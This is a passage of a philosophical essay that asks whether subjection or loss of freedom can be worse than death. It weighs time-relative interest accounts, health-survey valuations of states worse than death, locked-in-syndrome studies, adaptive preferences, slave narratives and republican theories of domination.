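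That answer saves the account from contradiction, but it also limits what the reversal can show. The woman who survives the camps still has a better life than she would have had by dying at 30. McMahan's case Suffering Now is another reason for caution. A doctor can save a fetus only with a treatment that causes it a few weeks of moderate suffering. It will then live for some years in a neutral state, followed by many happy years. The fetus has almost no ties to those happy years, yet McMahan expects most people to say that the doctor should treat it. If distant happiness can justify early suffering for a fetus, it should be able to do so for a woman who will remember her life before the camps. Her preference for death could also be ordinary short-sightedness, which would feel much the same to her.

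### When subjection changes the person

The constant-quality result assumes that ties fade at the same rate whether a person is free or subjected, but subjection might weaken them much faster. McKerlie describes a case of McMahan's called The Cure, in which the only treatment for a fatal disease causes permanent amnesia and a radical change of character. McMahan thinks the patient has only a weak interest in life after the treatment, however pleasant.

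Suppose a ruler remakes people in the same way, to live contentedly for 50 years at a quality of 0.9 but with only a tenth of their former ties. If we ignore ordinary fading, the new life is worth 45 units on the simple account but only 4.5 to the person about to undergo the change. She loses 45.5 of her 50 units, which is nearly as bad as death. It isn't worse than death, because discounting a positive number never makes it negative.

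Ordinary adaptation, such as ceasing to want to travel, is much milder but works in the same direction, so a person's later contentment doesn't necessarily defeat her present objection. Parfit imagined a young 19th-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away and lets only his wife revoke it, so that his older self can't take the land back. Broome thinks it incoherent for a person to have reason at one time to frustrate what she will have reason to do at another. McMahan, like many of Parfit's readers, finds it quite rational. A woman who faces servitude at 30 may likewise object to becoming someone who doesn't mind it.

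### The newborn reversal

The account has its largest effect on newborns. Millum measures health losses in years of healthy life and supposes that a newborn would otherwise live 80 healthy years. Because a newborn's ties to that future are weak, he multiplies the loss from death by 0.25, which gives 20. A lifelong disability that halves the quality of each year is a loss of 40, because the child grows up and suffers each year's loss in full. The child therefore seems better off dead than disabled, although by assumption her life with the disability is well worth living.

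Millum shows that this is a mistake when applied to a single child. If a doctor must either let her die or save her life but leave her with the disability, both futures depend on the same choice, and her present ties to both are equally weak. The multiplier then applies to the disability too, which counts as a loss of 10, compared with 20 for death, so the doctor should save her.

The ranking does reverse when the choice is between two children. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that can save one newborn from death or another from blindness, and blindness halves the quality of life. The child at risk of blindness will grow up whatever the hospital does, so her later interests will exist and count in full. If the other child dies, she never develops strong interests for death to frustrate. Millum accepts that preventing blindness then does twice as much good. He adds that the dying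 child is plausibly worse off, which could still be a reason to save her first.

If we replace blindness with servitude at 0.4 from birth, the enslaved child loses 48 units and the child who dies loses 20. A rescuer who considers only interests should free the enslaved child and let the other die, even though each child would be better off enslaved than dead.

These sums count each bad year once, when it happens. Counting only the strongest interest that the child ever has in each event also gives 48 units, because she usually has that interest when the event occurs. This rule is better than adding up all the interests she has at different times, which would count the same bad year repeatedly. At 20 she has an interest in not being in servitude at 50, and she still has it at 21 and 22. If her ties never weakened, adding these interests up continuously over 80 years would give 1,920 units,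 40 times what she actually loses. The same method would make a death at 40 far worse than a death at 20 that takes the same number of good years, simply because the older person has had longer to have an interest in avoiding it.

McKerlie points out that counting future interests has a drawback. For injuries, the account now gives nearly the same answers as the simple view it was meant to replace. The discount now applies only to death, because death prevents later interests from forming, and that difference produces the whole reversal.

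### A circle among three choices

Campbell (2019) argues in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* that treating newborn deaths as less serious leads to inconsistent choices. He imagines two sick newborns and a clinic that can have only one of three medicines.

| | Medicine X | Medicine Y | Medicine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Dies as a newborn | Dies at 30 | Dies at 70 |
| Ben | Dies at 80 | Dies at 80 | Dies as a newborn |

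We should choose Y over X, since Y gives Alex 30 years and leaves Ben no worse off. Anyone who thinks that a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's should choose Z over Y. But we should choose X over Z, because 80 years are better than 70. These preferences form a cycle, so someone who follows them might pay for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Campbell would give up the idea that newborn deaths count for less.

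We get the same circle with subjection if Alex lives to 70 in servitude under Y. Servitude is better for him than dying at birth, so Y beats X. Alex's loss of 42 units outweighs Ben's discounted loss from dying at 20, so Z beats Y, and X still beats Z.

McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* (2019) accepts the circle and calls it harmless. When the only choices are Y and Z, Alex will grow up either way, so his adult interests have their full weight. When X is also available, his growing up depends on the choice, and he becomes more like a child whom someone might or might not bring into existence. McMahan would then choose Y, because it is good for both children and neither could reasonably complain.

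In the subjection version, this means Alex's claim to freedom outweighs Ben's claim to life until somebody gains the option of letting Alex die. Campbell sees no reason why adding this option should change the ranking of the other two, and he seems to be right. A child shouldn't lose his claim to be free because someone gains an option that nobody ought to take. At the very least, McMahan's reply means that a newborn's claim against subjection has no fixed strength.

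### The Divergent Lives Problem

McMahan himself raised a further difficulty about the adult interests that make the newborn's claim so strong. A pregnant woman refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, knowing that both raise the risk of spina bifida, and her child is born with a serious case. Because of the condition's treatments and limits, the child grows up to have different friends, work, husband and children from those she would have had without it. By adulthood, most of what she cares about would have been missing from the healthier life. McMahan thinks that she may never have good reason to regret the injury, and he calls this the Divergent Lives Problem.

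Now suppose the woman on the power-station crew was born there. She loves her son, her friends and perhaps the work, and in a free life she would have had none of them. McMahan calls interests like these distinctive, because their objects belong to one particular life. They give her no reason to wish she had grown up free. Her generic interests, such as avoiding suffering, would have existed in either life, and she can base a complaint on them if the overseers beat her or keep her hungry. A child raised under political exclusion or benign control may have no such complaint.

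The problem affects her complaint about having grown up in servitude much more than any complaint about staying in it. At 30 she has her son and her friends, and freedom would let her see more of them, so releasing her now would serve interests she already has.

McMahan still thinks injuring the fetus is seriously wrong. He compares it to causing a less well-off child to exist instead of a different, better-off child, which can be wrong even though it is worse for nobody. This kind of reason can explain why nobody should raise children in servitude, but it doesn't belong to any particular person, so it gives none of those children a personal claim that could outweigh someone else's death.

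McKerlie questions the first step by asking why a person's time-relative interests can't be objective too, if her overall good can be objective enough to override her preference for the life she has. Freedom might then be in the worker's interest at 40 even if she would never trade her life for a free one. This answers the part of the problem that rests on preference, but not McMahan's other point, that the woman she would have become is so different from her that this other life is relevantly like a stranger's.

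An adult who loses her freedom at 30 has a much stronger complaint, because she already has interests that the ruler frustrates. McMahan imagines a woman of 60 who is glad she went to a particular university because she met the people she loves as a result, although another university would have given her a better life. Going to the other one was nevertheless in her interest at 18. Likewise, the 30-year-old can come to love people she met in captivity and keep her complaint about the capture.

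### Why suffering keeps its weight

Weak ties to a future self reduce concern about lost benefits more than concern about suffering. McMahan imagines that someone will erase all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain stays conscious, and will torture his body immediately afterwards. He thinks it would be rational to fear the torture, even though his only connection to the victim would be continuous consciousness. That connection would give him much less reason, if any, to look forward to a pleasure, and less reason to care about harms in the distant future.

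He also finds that other people's reasons to provide benefits depend more on whether anyone already has an interest at stake than their reasons to prevent suffering do. Saving a 60-year-old so that he lives to 80 seems more important than causing someone who will live to 80 to exist instead of someone who will die at 60. But preventing years of agony in an existing person seems only slightly more important, if at all, than causing someone who won't suffer it to exist instead of someone who will.

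Nils Holtug objects that the account relies on actualism, the view that only interests which exist at some time have moral weight. McMahan rejects actualism, partly because it can't guide a choice that will determine which interests exist. He instead explores a view on which others have a reason to prevent an individual's future suffering however weak that individual's present ties to the future are, but have a reason to provide future benefits only in proportion to those ties. Benefits can still compensate for suffering in the same life, so the view doesn't imply that every life that will contain pain should be ended. McMahan prefers a softer version, in which future benefits give some reason even without present ties, though a weaker one. McKerlie objects that the asymmetry between benefits and suffering needs an explanation that time-relative interests don't supply.

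Under the asymmetry, the ten years at −1 keep their full weight while good years still fade at 4%. This raises the loss in the front-loaded example from 23.2 to 24.9. If the same ten years come at the end, the loss rises from 13.3 to 21.6, which equals the loss from death. For a newborn facing lifelong torment, weak ties and an unusual upbringing hardly reduce the claim, because avoiding pain is a generic interest that she will have in any life.

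### Newborns, 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds

The two ways of measuring a loss also give different results for adults. The table assumes that servitude has a constant value of 0.4 and that the 80-year-old has ten more good years. The newborn's figures use Millum's multiplier and the others use 4% fading, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Person | Death | Servitude, measured by present ties | Servitude, with each year counted in full when it comes |
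|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| 30-year-old | 21.6 | 13.0 | 30 |
| 80-year-old | 8.2 | 4.9 | 6 |

A newborn's claim against servitude outweighs another newborn's claim against death only if the first newborn's later interests count in full. The Divergent Lives Problem could remove much of the 48 units, and nearly all of the claim if the subjection is comfortable. Torment is worse than death for a newborn on either measure.

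For the 30-year-old, death gives a much stronger claim when weighed by present ties, unless the hardship comes early. But she too will live on whether or not someone rescues her from servitude, so by the reasoning that applied to the newborn, her later interests should also count in full. Her claim would then be 30, compared with 21.6 for a stranger of the same age who faces death. Her claim exceeds the stranger's whenever ties fade faster than about 2.3% a year. Defenders of the account could accept that result or say that ties in ordinary adults hardly fade at all, which restores the original figures of 50 for death and 30 for servitude. The second option is more believable. Millum thinks even five-year-olds have the psychological unity needed for a full stake in their future, and most people are surer that they should save the dying stranger than of any rate of fading.

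An 80-year-old has too little time left for fading to matter much, and death is the greater loss on either measure. She is also too old to benefit from a regime that improves later. If its first ten years are at −1, she lives through only those years and loses 20 units even without fading, compared with 10 by dying. Dementia would change the figures again, because it can break her psychological connections to the rest of her life. McKerlie warns against assuming that it always does, since character and desires often outlast memory. Where it does, death is a small loss by this measure, but pain in captivity would still count almost in full.

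## Lives worse than death: what patients and enslaved people have judged

According to the loss formula, a person with the same prospects loses more from disempowerment than from death only if her years of subjection fall below the neutral level. How bad life has to get before that happens is partly a question of fact, and people's own judgments are evidence about it. Health economists have asked thousands of patients and healthy people to compare illness with death. Enslaved people often had to make a similar comparison for themselves, and some later wrote about it.

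### How surveys put a number on a life worse than death

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a life by its quality. *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) scores quality so that 0 means being dead and 1 means perfect health. It comes from NICE, the body that judges which treatments are good value for England's health service. The standard example uses the same scale but covers everything that makes a life go well, not only health.

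The usual way to place an illness on this scale is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. If the answer is *T* years, life with the illness is valued at *T*/10, as *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* explains. Someone who considers eight years in full health as good as ten in a wheelchair values life in a wheelchair at 0.8. The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The respondent imagines a treatment that either restores full health or kills her. If the lowest chance of success she would accept is 80%, her present state is valued at 0.8.

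Neither question works for a state that she thinks is worse than death, because she would accept no healthy years at all in exchange for escaping it. Interviewers get round this by putting ten healthy years in front of the bad ones. Suppose a woman says she would rather die now than spend ten years bedridden in extreme pain. The interviewer then offers her two lives. In one she has ten healthy years followed by the ten years in pain, and in the other she has only *x* healthy years and then dies. She prefers the second life when *x* is 10, and still prefers it at 5. At 3 she switches to the first, and at 4 she can't choose. If *U* is the value of a year in pain, then

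4 = 10 + 10*U*, so *U* = −0.6.

She would give up six healthy years to avoid ten years of pain. *Estimating the impact of pill burden on health utilities in hemodialysis therapy* gives the general formula, *x*/10 − 1.

This method can't produce a value below −1, since nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer. An older method, described by Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) in *People in states worse than dead*, has no such limit. Respondents compared immediate death with a mixture of time in the bad state and time in perfect health. If someone needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad one, the bad year is worth −9. A gamble can give the same result. In this version, she chooses between certain death and a treatment that will either restore full health or leave her in the bad state. If she would accept the treatment only with at least a 90% chance of full health,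 then 0.9 + 0.1*U* = 0, where *U* is the value of the bad state, and *U* is again −9. A few answers like that would dominate an average, so researchers rescale them. One common method turns −9 into −0.9. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, calls the floor of −1 rather arbitrary.

The lowest value that surveys of this kind can record is −1, which matters for torment. In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, 86 of the 334 negative answers were exactly −1, and some of the people who gave those 86 may have thought the state much worse than they could report. In the standard example, fifty years at −1 would be a loss of 100 units, twice the loss from death, and these surveys can't show that any fate is worse than that.

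The zero point is also uncertain. In theory, dying now should have a value of 0, the same as a life that lasts no time. In *Immediate Death*, Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago and found that these put immediate death below 0. With every year counted equally, its value was −2.1. With later years discounted at 23%, the rate that best fitted the answers, it was −0.28. With all years equal, the worst illness in the survey was therefore worth −1.03 compared with a life of no length, but 0.34 compared with dying now. With discounting, it was negative on both comparisons. Perhaps people dread the event of dying as well as the loss of years. If so, a survey that offers immediate death makes illness look better than the deprivation account would.

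Some critics object that nobody can compare a health state with being dead. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* likens this to comparing apples with the square root of minus one, since being dead may not be a state. This is Epicurus's worry again, and Broome's reply still works, because the trade-off asks people to choose between a longer life and a shorter one. The effect of context is harder to dismiss. *Does context matter?* reports that people in the United Kingdom judged 12.2% of health states worse than death when they were given only the description. When they also imagined having three months to live and little support, the share rose to 24.6%. It also roughly doubled in Australia and nearly tripled in Ireland.

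### What patients say

For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin and her colleagues interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over in a Philadelphia hospital, all with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. These patients, who were closer to death than most survey respondents, rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

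According to Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016), about 70% of patients rated incontinence as no better than death, and roughly the same share said this of relying on a breathing machine and of being unable to get out of bed. The figure was about 60% for constant confusion, 55% for a feeding tube and over half for needing care around the clock. Fewer than 15% said it of using a wheelchair, constant moderate pain or being unable to leave home, according to Albert (2016) in *Worse than death?...Dependence*. On the whole, these patients minded depending on machines and other people far more than they minded pain or confinement, which may be relevant to how people would judge subjection.

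It may be wrong to take these ratings literally. None of the 180 patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records, as The Pennsylvania Gazette reports, although most had just rated life on a breathing machine as no better than death. Doctors may never have asked them about limits, or the patients may have expected to recover. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments* warns that people who call a condition worse than death don't necessarily mean they would want to die if they had it. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin writes that most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated, and that people asked about one bad feature of a life tend to forget the rest of it.

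Patients give much more favourable answers when researchers ask about the health they actually have. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients in four American hospitals a time trade-off question. On average, the patients judged a year in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, a value of 0.81. Fewer than a third called their quality of life very good or excellent, yet 68.6% would give up at most one month in twelve to be in excellent health, and 41% would give up no time at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*.

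At the other extreme, 25 patients would have given up a year in their current health for two healthy weeks or less. The question could not record a value below zero, so some of the 25 may have thought their lives worse than death. Tsevat and colleagues also left out hospice and psychiatric patients, and anyone too ill to interview, which must have raised the average. Still, the results give people who decide on a patient's behalf reason to doubt their own judgment, because a fifth of the relatives and other surrogates underestimated by three months or more what the year was worth to the patient.

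### Locked-in syndrome

A person with locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and usually communicates by moving the eyes or blinking. It is one of the first conditions people mention when imagining a fate worse than death. *A new method for valuing health* reports that 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to any illness they were shown. Fourteen of them couldn't think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die than live with it for ten years. The other four named conditions connected with locked-in syndrome, cancer and the vegetative state.

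For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. They had been locked in for a median of eight years. Each rated their present well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven (72%) rated it 0 or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia, four wanted it.

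On this scale, 0 is a point between a person's best and worst times and has no fixed relation to the neutral level. A life rated −4 may still be worth living, and a life rated +1 might not be if the person's earlier life was wretched. The sample probably overrepresents happy people, since the most miserable members may not have replied, and those who skipped the well-being questions had more pain. Carers helped to communicate the answers. More than half of the respondents had recovered some speech, and 70% could move a limb a little. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, which is the hardest result to interpret. Perhaps they were content to go on living but not eager to, which would put them above the neutral level by less than their ratings suggest.

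Even with these allowances, four requests for euthanasia out of 59 is a low number for a condition that so many people imagine as unbearable. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a follow-up study in which researchers surveyed 39 locked-in patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life was stable or better.

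### Imagining a condition and living in it

Healthy people see locked-in syndrome very differently. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports research by Jacob Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8% of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and another 38.9% were unsure. Carers and relatives also underestimate patients' quality of life, according to a 2023 review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*.

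The same gap appears in the values that governments use, which come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Britain has taken its values from members of the public, most of whom have to imagine the conditions. Schneider contrasts them with a Swedish set for which about 45,000 people valued their own health at the time.

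| Values | Who judged | Value of the worst state | Adults in England below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s | About 3,000 members of the public | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, 2018 | 996 members of the public | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | 1,200 members of the public | −0.567 | 1.2% |
| Sweden | About 45,000 people judging their own health | 0.34 | None |

The newest British values come from Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, and NICE has used them since 27 August 2026. The English percentages are from Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, who applied the 2018 and 2026 values to the same answers from the same 7,169 people. The number living in a state "worse than death" nearly doubled with the change of values, though nobody's health had changed. (The 1.5% is from a slightly earlier survey.)

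Bernfort and colleagues checked whether people in such states agreed. Among 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over, 115 had health that scored below zero on the 1990s UK values. About 45% of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with life. A majority were unhappy, but people can be unhappy for years without being better off dead. The Swedish figure of 0.34 describes a group, so some people in the worst state may put their own lives well below zero while others rate theirs much higher.

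Outsiders misjudge patients' lives, according to Schneider, because they think about the moment of loss and ignore everything that stays the same. People who imagine losing the use of their legs picture the stairs at home and forget that they would still enjoy their friends. Patients also adapt by taking up what they can still do and caring less about the rest, which psychologists call a response shift. This may be why people who had been locked in for longer were more often happy in Bruno and colleagues' survey. But unhappy patients may have died sooner, which would produce the same pattern without anyone adapting.

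### Adapted people and lowered standards

If people adapt to almost anything, their contentment could be poor evidence of how well they are doing. The philosopher Jon Elster made this objection in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference is adaptive in Elster's sense because it formed without his choosing it and was caused by the lack of an alternative. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with those of people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and those of people who have tried both options and learned which they like. One sign that a preference is adaptive is that it reverses once the other option becomes available.

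Writing about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a theory that counts only pleasure or satisfied desire will understate what they lack. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were by most accounts much worse off. Martha Nussbaum built on this work in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and concluded that a just society must secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, whether or not people have learned to do without them. The list includes taking part in political choices, so on her view even a contented person who is excluded from politics has lost something important.

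Critics reply that it is easy to diagnose lowered standards in people whose lives one would hate to lead. Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in 2009 that dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive assumes that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that women who put up with deprivation have often made a sensible trade-off among the options they have, and know what they are missing. She warned against treating such women as if they could not judge their own lives.

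Testimony from an Indian widow supports Khader. *The Plight of Hindu Widows as Described by a Widow Herself*, published in *The Gospel in All Lands* in 1889, is by an anonymous woman of a well-to-do caste in the Punjab. She describes relatives who starve, beat and insult widows and take charge of their money. She says wives are their husbands' slaves and widows are worse off still. She had not lowered her standards, and some of the widows near Calcutta may have felt as she did but seen no point in telling an interviewer.

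Much of this dispute does not affect the comparison with death. Sen and Nussbaum were asking how much deprived people lack, and nobody in the debate needs to say that those people would be better off dead. Suppose the woman on the maintenance crew rates her life at 0.8, and a critic convinces us that she has forgotten what freedom is like and that the true figure is 0.4. Her loss over 50 years rises from 10 units to 30, which gives her a much stronger complaint, but it is still well below the 50 she would lose by dying. Schneider thinks it absurd to tell patients who find their lives worth living that they are mistaken and would be better off dead. He is nearly always right about this, though a captive who lives for a rescue that will never come might be an exception.

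### What enslaved people wrote

American slavery ranged from servitude to torment, and the people who lived through it disagreed about how it compared with death. In his *Interesting Narrative* (1789), Olaudah Equiano wrote that when he was taken aboard a slave ship as a child, he wished for death and would have sought it if the crew had given him the chance. He also wrote that he would gladly have changed places with "the meanest slave in my own country", where he had already been enslaved. Some scholars believe he was born in South Carolina and drew on other people's memories of the crossing, though most accept his account. Equiano bought his freedom in 1766, and later married, had two daughters and campaigned against the slave trade.

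Frederick Douglass wrote in his *Narrative* of 1845 that he had often wished himself dead, and that without the hope of freedom he would probably have killed himself. He was describing his years in Baltimore. He had better food and clothes there than on the plantation, but he had learned to read, and understanding his condition made it harder to bear. Later, during a brutal year under a farmer known for breaking slaves, he again thought of killing himself, and said that hope and fear together had stopped him.

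Harriet Jacobs hid for nearly seven years in a tiny space under a roof, close enough to hear her children, before she escaped to the North. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), she wrote that she had sometimes wished her son would die in infancy, but when he fell ill and seemed about to die, she prayed harder for his life than she had ever prayed for his death. Looking back, she called this a mockery, because "death is better than slavery". She was sincere in both the prayer and the later remark, and no survey question would have captured both.

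The historian Terri Snyder's *The Power to Die* (2015) examines enslaved people who did end their lives, from capture and the Atlantic crossing to the plantations of British North America. The surviving records don't allow a reliable estimate of how common suicide was, partly because captains and slaveholders kept most of them and saw the dead as lost property. Snyder shows how differently people understood these deaths. Slaveholders often blamed a stubborn temperament, while abolitionists presented the dead as victims of slavery's cruelty and sometimes as heroes. Descendants of enslaved people passed down stories of Africans who had flown home.

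### Margaret Garner

In January 1856 Margaret Garner escaped from Kentucky to Cincinnati, in the free state of Ohio, with her husband, his parents and her four children. Within hours, slave catchers and federal marshals surrounded the house where the family was hiding. Before they could take the family, Garner killed her two-year-old daughter, Mary, and tried to kill her other children so that nobody could return them to slavery.

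The legal case that followed was about whether Ohio could try her for murder or federal law required her return. Her abolitionist supporters wanted the murder charge because a trial would keep her in Ohio. Her lawyer said the adults would go singing to the gallows rather than back to slavery. The court sent them back, and Garner died of typhoid in the Deep South two years later. Her husband said that before she died, she told him never to marry again in slavery, but to live in hope of freedom.

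The case is strong evidence of what Garner believed that day, since few parents would kill a child if they saw any tolerable future for her. Many people have gone further and taken it as proof that slavery is worse than death. Unlike most survey respondents, Garner knew the life she was judging, and historians suspect that her enslaver had sexually abused her. She may well have expected the same for Mary, a future closer to torment than to servitude.

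But Garner was deciding for someone else, in minutes, with armed men outside. Even without such pressure, hospital surrogates who know their relatives well often misjudge them. Her last advice to her husband suggests that she thought an enslaved life could still be worth living if there was hope at the end of it. Slavery in the United States ended in 1865, when Mary would have been about 11, so the whole lifetime in slavery that Garner feared for her was probably much worse than the life Mary would have had. Garner could not have known this, and it doesn't make her judgement unreasonable.

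### Why people's choices don't settle the matter

Most enslaved people went on living, but this is only weak evidence that their lives were above the neutral level. Some had no opportunity to kill themselves, as Equiano's account shows. Some were afraid of dying, which isn't the same as thinking life worth living. Others held religious beliefs that forbade suicide. According to the scholar Wilfred Samuels, Equiano's tradition taught that suicide would cut him off from his ancestors for ever.

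Family is harder to interpret as a reason for staying alive. A mother may stay alive because her children make an otherwise dreadful life good for her, which would show that her life is above the neutral level. Or she may stay alive only because they need her, which would not show this. Jacobs wrote as though both were true of her.

Hope weakens the inference most here. Douglass said he stayed alive because he expected to be free one day, so he was choosing some years of slavery followed by freedom. A person facing permanent disempowerment doesn't have that option. If Douglass was right about himself, he might have chosen death had he believed he would never be free.

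The choices of those who died are no easier to interpret. Many captives believed that death would take them back to Africa and their families, so they were comparing slavery with going home, whereas the deprivation account compares it with nonexistence. Historians have often noted that newly captured people seemed most at risk of suicide, and people at that stage are the least able to predict how they will feel later. Bruno and colleagues recommend that doctors delay acting on a newly locked-in patient's request to die for the same reason, since well-being may take up to a year to settle. That advice assumes good care in the meantime, which captives on slave ships did not receive.

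It also matters whether someone is choosing death or only risking it. Robert Falls, interviewed in his nineties in the 1930s about his memories of slavery, said that if he had his life over again he would die fighting rather than be a slave. He added that enslaved people hadn't known any better at the time, which is close to what Elster or Sen would have said about him. But a man who fights might win. If a year of freedom is worth 1, a year of servitude 0.4 and death 0, fighting for freedom is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 40%, even though servitude is much better than death. Patrick Henry may have meant his demand for liberty or death in the same way.

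What people said about slavery while they were enslaved is even less reliable. Douglass tells of an enslaved man who told a stranger on the road that his master treated him badly. The stranger was his master, who had so many slaves that they didn't all know him by sight, and a few weeks later he sold the man to a trader from Georgia. Douglass wrote that after such cases, slaves nearly always said they were contented when asked. The people who wrote the narratives could speak freely because they had escaped or bought their freedom, but for the same reason hardly any of them can tell us how a whole life in slavery looks to the person who lived it.

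### From illness to subjection

Values from health surveys such as the EQ-5D can't be applied directly to subjection. The EQ-5D has no question about freedom, so the schoolteacher with no vote would score a perfect 1 if she was well, and the woman on the maintenance crew might too. The values could help only with the captive in the cell, who might have extreme problems on all five questions. At the 2026 British value of −0.567 for that state, his 50 years would be worth about −28 units. Relative to 50 years in full health, he would lose 78 units, compared with 50 if he died. At the Swedish value of 0.34, his years would be worth 17 units, and he would lose only 33.

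The Swedish figure is the wrong one for the captive, although it comes from people with direct experience. Those people were ill at home or in care, with others trying to help them. Of the locked-in patients in France, 64% had a partner and 82% were comfortable in their personal relationships. The captive sees nobody who cares about him, and the people around him cause his pain. Respondents rated more illnesses below zero when researchers asked them to imagine a short life with little support, and they would presumably rate even more below zero if the people around them were hostile. People may also adapt more slowly when someone else is inflicting the harm and could stop at any time.

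The evidence from illness is most useful for benign control. Locked-in patients depend on others for nearly everything, yet most of those who answered were happy, so dependence on people who treat us well doesn't by itself make life worse than death. Rubin's patients greatly feared dependence, but most were imagining it. The comparison is still imperfect, because a carer who ignored a patient's wishes would be breaking the law, while the ruler of the man by the coast would not. We can therefore learn little from patients about whether being at a ruler's mercy is an injustice.

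The narratives are better evidence about servitude than anything hospital patients have reported. They show that people who had experienced forced labour could find it worse than death and could also find reasons to go on, sometimes within the same year. Slavery usually involved violence, hunger and the sale of relatives, which made it harsher than the maintenance crew's servitude, so the narratives give no strong reason to rate her life as worse than death. They do give good reason to fear that real servitude would seldom stay as mild as hers.

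The patients' judgments don't cover political exclusion, but the narratives of enslaved people provide surprisingly clear evidence about it. Jacobs found freedom worth seven years in hiding, even without a vote. She never had one, in the South or in the North, because she died in 1897, before American women could vote nationally.

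## Whether subjection wrongs a person in ways that death does not

Most people who rank death above subjection do so without calculating anything. A dead woman can't vote, travel or choose her work, and she has lost her friends as well, so it is hard to see how subjection could be worse. This reasoning, the inclusion argument, has three premises:

1. Death takes every power that disempowerment takes.
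2. Death also takes goods that disempowerment leaves, such as friendship and pleasure.
3. If one fate takes everything that another takes, and more, it is at least as serious.

If all three are true, death is at least as serious as disempowerment for people with the same prospects. The argument doesn't use invented units, so it is more attractive than the loss formula to anyone who doubts that we can measure the value of a life in numbers.

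The second premise is hard to deny, and the first is nearly true, with the small exception that the dead keep a few powers. A woman who dies in a free country can leave her flat to her niece, and a court will enforce her will, while a ruler might forbid inheritance altogether.

The third premise fails as it stands, because a fate can add bad things as well as take good ones away. The captive in the cell keeps his memories, which death would take, but he is in pain and the dead are not. The premise holds only if the fate that takes less adds nothing bad enough to outweigh the goods it leaves. With that amendment, the argument still works for political exclusion, provided that the schoolteacher loses her say but takes on no new burden. For benign control and servitude, we need to know whether being ruled itself adds something bad, apart from any pain or frustrated plans.

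### The kindly master

The republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, gives the best-known reason to think that subjection wrongs a person. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) holds that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her in that respect, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

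Some domination is trivial, but in Pettit's view domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others and moving house. People are secure enough in these liberties when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explains that the Romans illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is kind. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, this slave could be perfectly free. Pettit thinks the man is still a slave because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

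Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, denies that such a master is possible. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner even when he isn't pushing against it, since otherwise he could become free just by not trying to leave. In the same way, a law interferes with people who never break it, and a slave's owner interferes with him just by owning him. This fits the man by the coast fairly well, because a rule that he may not marry without permission already restricts him, even though the system grants every request. But if benign control is bad because it closes off options, death closes them off too, and the inclusion argument covers this case.

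To test whether domination adds anything more, suppose the ruler doesn't require anyone to ask permission. The man marries and moves without telling it. It could stop him, but it never does and never will. Pettit would say that the man still has a complaint. Another agent's power over us gives us two reasons for concern. One depends on how likely the agent is to use that power. The other is that we are subject to it, and this reason remains however unlikely the agent is to use it.

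Someone could accept this and still defend the inclusion argument, because the dead lack non-domination too. Domination is a problem for the argument only if it is a positive evil. We can test this by comparing him with a castaway who has the same comforts and company but no ruler. Neither is a citizen of a free republic, yet the ruled man's position seems worse in at least one respect. That suggests domination is a positive evil, though the difference isn't very large.

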